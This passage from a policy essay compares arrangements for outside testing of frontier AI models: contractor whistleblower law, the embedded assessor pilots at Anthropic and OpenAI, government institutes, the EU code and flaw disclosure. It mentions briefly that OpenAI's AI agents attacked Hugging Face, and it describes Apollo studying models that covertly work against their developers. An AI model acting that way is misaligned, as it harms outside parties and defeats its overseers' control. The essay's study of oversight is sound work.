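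These cases don't show how OpenAI would treat a contracted biologist who spoke out. Employees usually see more confidential information than contractors and have to follow more internal rules, and they may have more money at stake. In 2024, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A biologist paid by the hour would rarely have as much to lose, but would also have less public support if the work stopped.

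The autumn dismissals could still affect outside testers, who rely on employees to explain how a model works and what the company has changed. If employees think they could be fired for talking to testers, they will probably say less. The three researchers also worried that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

### Losses the law can't easily repair

The federal bill would forbid blacklisting and discrimination in the terms of a contractor's work. But if a company didn't hire a biologist again, the biologist would have to show that their warning contributed to a decision the company never had to explain. This is one reason the lack of well-known cases involving contractors isn't very reassuring.

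Even a contractor who won a case under the bill might not get much. The bill offers double back pay, plus damages and legal costs. For an assignment like those of the GPT-4 testers who spoke to the Financial Times, double pay would typically be $2,000 to $8,000. The contractor would first have to complain to the Labor Department, and could go to court only if the department had not decided the case within 180 days, by which time the company might have released another model.

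The EU directive goes further by treating loss of business and early cancellation of a contract as possible forms of retaliation. But no law can make another AI company hire a tester known for talking to reporters. A law also can't easily stop colleagues from turning against someone, which may be part of what the anonymous Midwestern scientist feared.

Foreign researchers may have more to lose. Gitau and colleagues note that the federal bill does not specifically prohibit employers from retaliating through someone's visa status. A junior researcher on a visa therefore has much stronger reasons to stay quiet than an established scientist such as Relman or Esvelt.

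## Which arrangements would give outside testers more weight?

Relman could tell the Times that his client's safeguards were insufficient, but he couldn't name the company. There is also no sign that the company gave him a reasoned reply before launch. No arrangement now in use would reliably have given him both that reply and permission to name the company. Some would have come close if they had existed in the summer of 2025 and had covered biologists.

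The newest option is the embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside a company and has access to its internal systems or staff. Anthropic and OpenAI both started such programmes in autumn 2026. The main alternatives are government testing, European rules and a proposed system for reporting flaws. These arrangements differ in how much testers see, who controls publication, whether testers may describe the limits they worked under, who pays, and whether anyone has to consider the findings before launch.

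### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. It said it wanted evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. The team's six members received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

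*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasised that METR publishes its own conclusions and that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can, however, require redactions. A week after the announcement, *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) asked whether this approach would create meaningful oversight.

METR's next big report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redactions. It also published a table of the important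 evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. On 4 December the company refused to give the committee either the unredacted report or the missing information. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) acknowledged on the company's behalf that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

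So testers who can publish their conclusions can't necessarily publish the evidence for them. METR's readers have to trust its judgement, much as the Times's readers had to trust Relman's. METR's readers are still better off, because they know which company it examined and roughly what is missing, and Anthropic has had to answer questions about it.

METR's statements about redactions can also help a company, because they are more convincing than the company's own assurance that it removed only what it had to. In 2025, METR read both the full and the redacted drafts of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance (METR, 2025).

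Under these terms, Relman could have named the company and stated his verdict. He would still have had no say in the launch.

### OpenAI's four pilots

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Two are new to this story: Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside them.

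| Assessor | What it examines | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward); later, its monitoring systems | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar faults | Six weeks from early December |
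| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings published as the work goes on |

Goodfire's work is the least like an outside assessment because its main readers are OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought it looked a lot like contract work.

Apollo will publish two reports. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them, and can list the questions it could not assess. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential to the pilot.

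With these rights, Relman could have said which version he tested, how long he had, and whether the company let him check the new safeguards, even if a contract had kept the whole conversation secret. Those details would not help an attacker, and they would have let readers judge how much to rely on his account.

Apollo faces a stricter rule on what it learns from talking to staff. It can publish this information only if it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If an employee told an Apollo assessor that the company had postponed fixing a weakness a biologist had reported, OpenAI could keep that out of the assessor's report by declining to confirm it, unless Apollo could establish it independently. But Apollo may say that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

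Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its agreement in the most detail. Transluce staff, whom OpenAI must first approve, will work with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and tests, and the company's written safety arguments. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

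Transluce controls its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. Under these terms, a biologist who found a dangerous answer in a pre-release model could not warn the public before launch. The publication ban would presumably no longer apply if OpenAI released that model, but the finding might stay secret if it released a different version.

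Disagreements over access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take them to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly, and the committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

That last provision could make the most difference, because the committee can delay a major release. Labenz lost his place testing GPT-4 after he went to a board member, whereas an assessor with Transluce's terms has an approved way to reach the people who can stop a launch. But Transluce has been promised only a hearing, with no guarantee of a reasoned answer, and the pilot's dates are not tied to any release.

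OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. The principles it published in September give a laboratory time to fix problems first, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible when someone could use the weakness to plan an attack. But if the company launches the model during the delay, the public is exposed to the problem without knowing about it. A fairer rule would let a company delay publication only while it held back the model or the affected feature.

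### Is this what Altman promised?

On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged employee-level access for outside evaluators. Anthropic had just made a similar promise, and details were emerging of how OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. The November agreements give much less access. Transluce, which had no reason to understate its access, says it is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access."

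Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can talk substantively. An employee with a complaint about OpenAI would probably hesitate to contact Apollo under that rule, especially after the dismissals that autumn.

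OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz thought the programme might well satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but not Altman's stronger pledge. He was still glad OpenAI had done it, because the company had acted voluntarily and picked credible partners.

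The critics are right about the broken promise, but how much it matters depends on what the assessor is trying to find out. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo therefore needs to see training records and how staff use models internally. A biologist can learn whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice by talking to the right version of it, but would need access to Slack, or something like it, to find out what happened to the warning afterwards.

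### Do any of the agreements cover biology?

None of OpenAI's four pilots is about biological weapons. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. But Constantin reports that in September OpenAI wanted outsiders with partial knowledge of its systems to test whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks and prevent uplift in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI may arrange such tests later.

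The people with employee-like access at Anthropic come from METR, whose published reviews of the company cover automated research and misaligned behaviour. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which has expertise in biosecurity, but METR has the deepest access and the strongest publication rights. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' summary of her remarks.

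The agreements are also with organisations, not individuals, so a professor like Relman, hired to test a chatbot from home in the evenings, gets nothing from them unless he joins one of the chosen groups. An organisation can negotiate its terms, employ a lawyer and turn down a bad contract without losing its only link to the industry, while an individual usually signs whatever the company sends.

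The simplest remedy would be to give a biology organisation the rights that METR has at Anthropic and let it bring in specialists for short periods. The organisation would hold the contract and could publish a panel's verdicts, so no single scientist would have to be the public critic.

### Who pays the assessors?

Companies usually pay the biologists who test their models. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Declining payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves others. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that unconditional donations from OpenAI employees made up 6% of its revenue in 2025, and those from Anthropic employees made up 32%. It received nothing directly from AI developers.

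METR has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*, so it could probably survive losing one company's cooperation. The companies also give METR the model access and free usage it needs for its research.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that such organisations are too close to the industry. It examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve that includes METR and Transluce and that published an open letter on how embedded evaluation should work. Bak-Coleman argues that many of its members share funders and that staff move between them and AI companies. Transluce will use the forum's independence standard, AEF-1, to document the conditions of its pilot. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and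 pending job offers.

His best point is that AEF-1 can't stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. Even a well-funded evaluator depends on the company for the unreleased model, which nobody else can supply. As a reader of METR's pilot report commented, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR disclosed that it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the participating companies, which might have been useful to customers and to a biologist deciding whom to warn.

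Still, METR seems willing to criticize the companies it works with. When it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, METR pointed out that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no." The error was small, but it favored Anthropic, and outsiders without the survey data would have struggled to spot it.

A public fund could pay testers so they don't depend on the company's money, but only a law or a binding promise from the company could guarantee them access to the next model.

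### Government testing

Government testers don't need to win the next contract from an AI company. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October. Each institute ran its own tests, covering biological capabilities, cybersecurity, software development and the strength of the safeguards. In November they published a long technical report that named the company and model and described the methods (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

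On most of the five points, this arrangement is better than Relman's. The testers were public employees, taxpayers paid for the work, and readers knew what the testers had examined. But the full report appeared about four weeks after the launch. The institutes could advise Anthropic beforehand, but could not make it delay the launch or explain itself publicly.

The British institute has since tested OpenAI's biological safeguards repeatedly, which gives it more experience than most outside biologists can get. But the companies give it access voluntarily. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also depends on political support. In April 2026, an AI policy newsletter reported under the headline *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* that the centre was about to get a new director.

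If Relman had done his test for a government institute, the institute could have named the company in its report. But he might have been no freer to speak for himself, since public employees also have duties of confidentiality. A company might answer an official more carefully than it would a consultant, but in Britain and the United States it has no general duty to do so before launch.

### What Europe requires

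The European Union goes further with its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed.

Its chapter on safety and security names biological weapons among the risks that makers of the most capable models must assess. Signatories must run their own tests and also bring in qualified independent evaluators. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed thoroughly, and when the company looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, but couldn't find any. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

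The second exception could matter a lot in biology, where few people are qualified. If companies offered unattractive contracts and the best biologists declined, the companies might be able to say that nobody suitable was available.

By the time a company that has signed the code puts a model on the European market, it normally has to send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The report should include the outside evaluators' reports as far as confidentiality obligations allow. This comes closer than any other current rule to requiring a reasoned reply to testers. But the explanation goes to the regulator, and the tester and the public may not see it. The code also doesn't cancel a tester's non-disclosure agreement.

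The code requires companies to do more for outsiders who examine a model after its release. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate against evaluators who act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure procedure. Under that procedure, the company can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless publishing would materially increase the risk.

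Under those terms, a biologist could test a helpful-only version and publish a verdict naming the company about six weeks after reporting the problem. That would have solved much of Relman's difficulty, but later than he needed. He would also have needed the company to accept his application and the AI Office to enforce the rule. The office gained the power to fine companies only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly it will apply the code.

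### Reporting flaws to every company affected

Many of the April transcripts came from public products, and the testers had no obvious place to send them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, proposed adapting a practice from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw normally reports it privately, gives the company time to fix it and then publishes.

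Their proposal has three parts. Researchers would submit standard reports that say which system they used, what went wrong and how to reproduce it. Companies would accept reports about a wide range of flaws. They would also promise not to punish people who followed the rules, similar to the safe harbour that some of the same researchers had proposed earlier. A central body would pass each report to every company whose products might share the problem.

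The third part would work well for conversations like Esvelt's. Jailbreaks often work on several companies' chatbots, and the same may be true of ways of asking for dangerous biological advice. Currently, a scientist has to contact each company separately or go to a newspaper. A central body could alert every company at once, including those whose chatbots the scientist had never tested.

The proposal would have helped Relman less. It mainly concerns systems that people outside the company can already use, so it wouldn't have overridden his contract or gotten him a reply before launch. If he had found the same weakness in the public product, he could have reported it, named the company and eventually published his view of its response.

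Biological findings also need to be published differently from most computer flaws, because a plan for an attack stays useful after the chatbot stops providing it. The final report should therefore name the company, describe the general kind of failure and the company's response, and leave out the conversation.

### Letting a few people see the evidence

Leaving out the conversation brings back the problem of trust. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in October 2025, offers a way to reduce that problem. Bruce Wittmann, Tessa Alexanian and colleagues examined whether AI could disguise dangerous proteins from the software that checks DNA orders, and they exposed weaknesses in the screening.

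The researchers used AI tools to redesign known proteins of concern on a computer, then ran the new sequences through several screening programs, which missed many of them. The team privately told the programs' makers, most of whom improved their software before the paper came out. Even the improved programs missed about 3% of the sequences most likely to still work.

Other scientists needed the data to check the study, but an attacker could have used it to get past screening. The researchers therefore published the paper openly and gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, known as IBBIS, which controls access to it:

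1. The material is sorted into tiers according to how hazardous it is, from summaries to sensitive data and software.
2. A researcher who wants access says who they are, where they work and what they intend to do.
3. Biosecurity experts review the request.
4. An approved researcher signs an agreement that includes confidentiality terms, and then receives the material for that tier.

IBBIS can release material more widely if the material becomes less dangerous. The arrangement also includes money to keep it going and provides for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

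A similar system could hold chatbot transcripts. The public would see the company's name, the type of help and the tester's verdict. Vetted researchers could read a summary with the most dangerous details removed, and a few specialists could read the whole conversation. The specialists could compare it with search engine results to test Google's claim that its chatbot's answers were already public. The Times did something like this informally when it showed transcripts to outside experts.

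Wittmann and colleagues, however, controlled their own data and could choose to deposit it, while a contracted tester would probably need the company's agreement to do so. Tiered access would have let someone other than Relman and the company judge whether his alarm was justified, but it would not have given him permission to name his client or entitled him to a reply.

One risk is that a single careless or dishonest reader could permanently leak a transcript. Another is that whoever approves the requests could favour friends or exclude critics. These are reasons to keep the top tier very small, but weaker reasons to leave the company as the only institution that can check a tester's claim.

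### How the options compare

| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication | Can testers describe their limits? | Who pays | Influence on launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published supplier terms | Whatever the company provides | Company must approve | Only with approval | Usually the company | Advice only |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's | METR, subject to redactions | Yes | METR relies on donations; companies provide free model use | Advice and public criticism |
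| OpenAI's pilots | Selected models, records and staff | Assessors, subject to redactions and delays | Yes, for Apollo and Transluce | Transluce is unpaid | Transluce's full findings go to a board committee |
| Government institutes | What companies agree to share | Institutes issue their own reports | Usually, in those reports | Taxpayers | Advice only in Britain and the US |
| EU code, before launch | Enough to assess the risk | Reports go to the regulator | To the regulator, within confidentiality terms | Usually the company | Company must justify its decision to the regulator |
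| Coordinated flaw disclosure | Mostly public products | The finder, after a delay | Yes | The finder, or a reward scheme | Only on later versions |

The embedded agreements are strongest on access and on honesty about limits. The European code is the only option that makes a company justify a launch to someone with legal power over it. Neither offers testers a written answer to a specific warning while the company can still change its plans, which is what Relman most obviously lacked.

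A company could give outside testers more weight through an ordinary contract, without giving them a place inside the company or a veto over launch. The contract could require the company to respond in writing, before launch, to any serious finding, saying whether it accepts the finding and what it will do. After launch, the tester could name the client, state a general verdict and say whether the response was adequate. Everything else could stay confidential. This would have met all three needs in the April case.

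### What more influence would cost

Leaks are the companies' most reasonable worry. Every outsider with a company laptop is another person an attacker could target or a competitor could try to recruit. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes nothing sensitive was reached in either incident, but it now holds far more valuable information than a typical research nonprofit does.

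Careful assessment also takes longer than AI companies like to wait. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, but OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 only two months after releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A thorough assessment can therefore arrive after the company has moved on to another model. Requiring a written reply would add days rather than months, though even a few days' delay can hurt a company racing a competitor.

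Companies could also end most of these arrangements if they lost interest. OpenAI has said it intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027, but the two have not settled the details. If the first report embarrasses OpenAI, the company's response will show more about the programme than the November announcement did.

The shortage of experts is harder to solve, and embedding could make it worse. Embedded testers have to spend weeks or months in a company's office, accept security checks and disclose their conflicts of interest. OpenAI's protocols also include "cool off" periods. Full-time evaluators can plan their careers around these conditions, but a professor with a laboratory and students usually can't. If the strongest rights go only to people who embed, companies will hear less from specialists like Relman, or will keep hiring them on the old terms.
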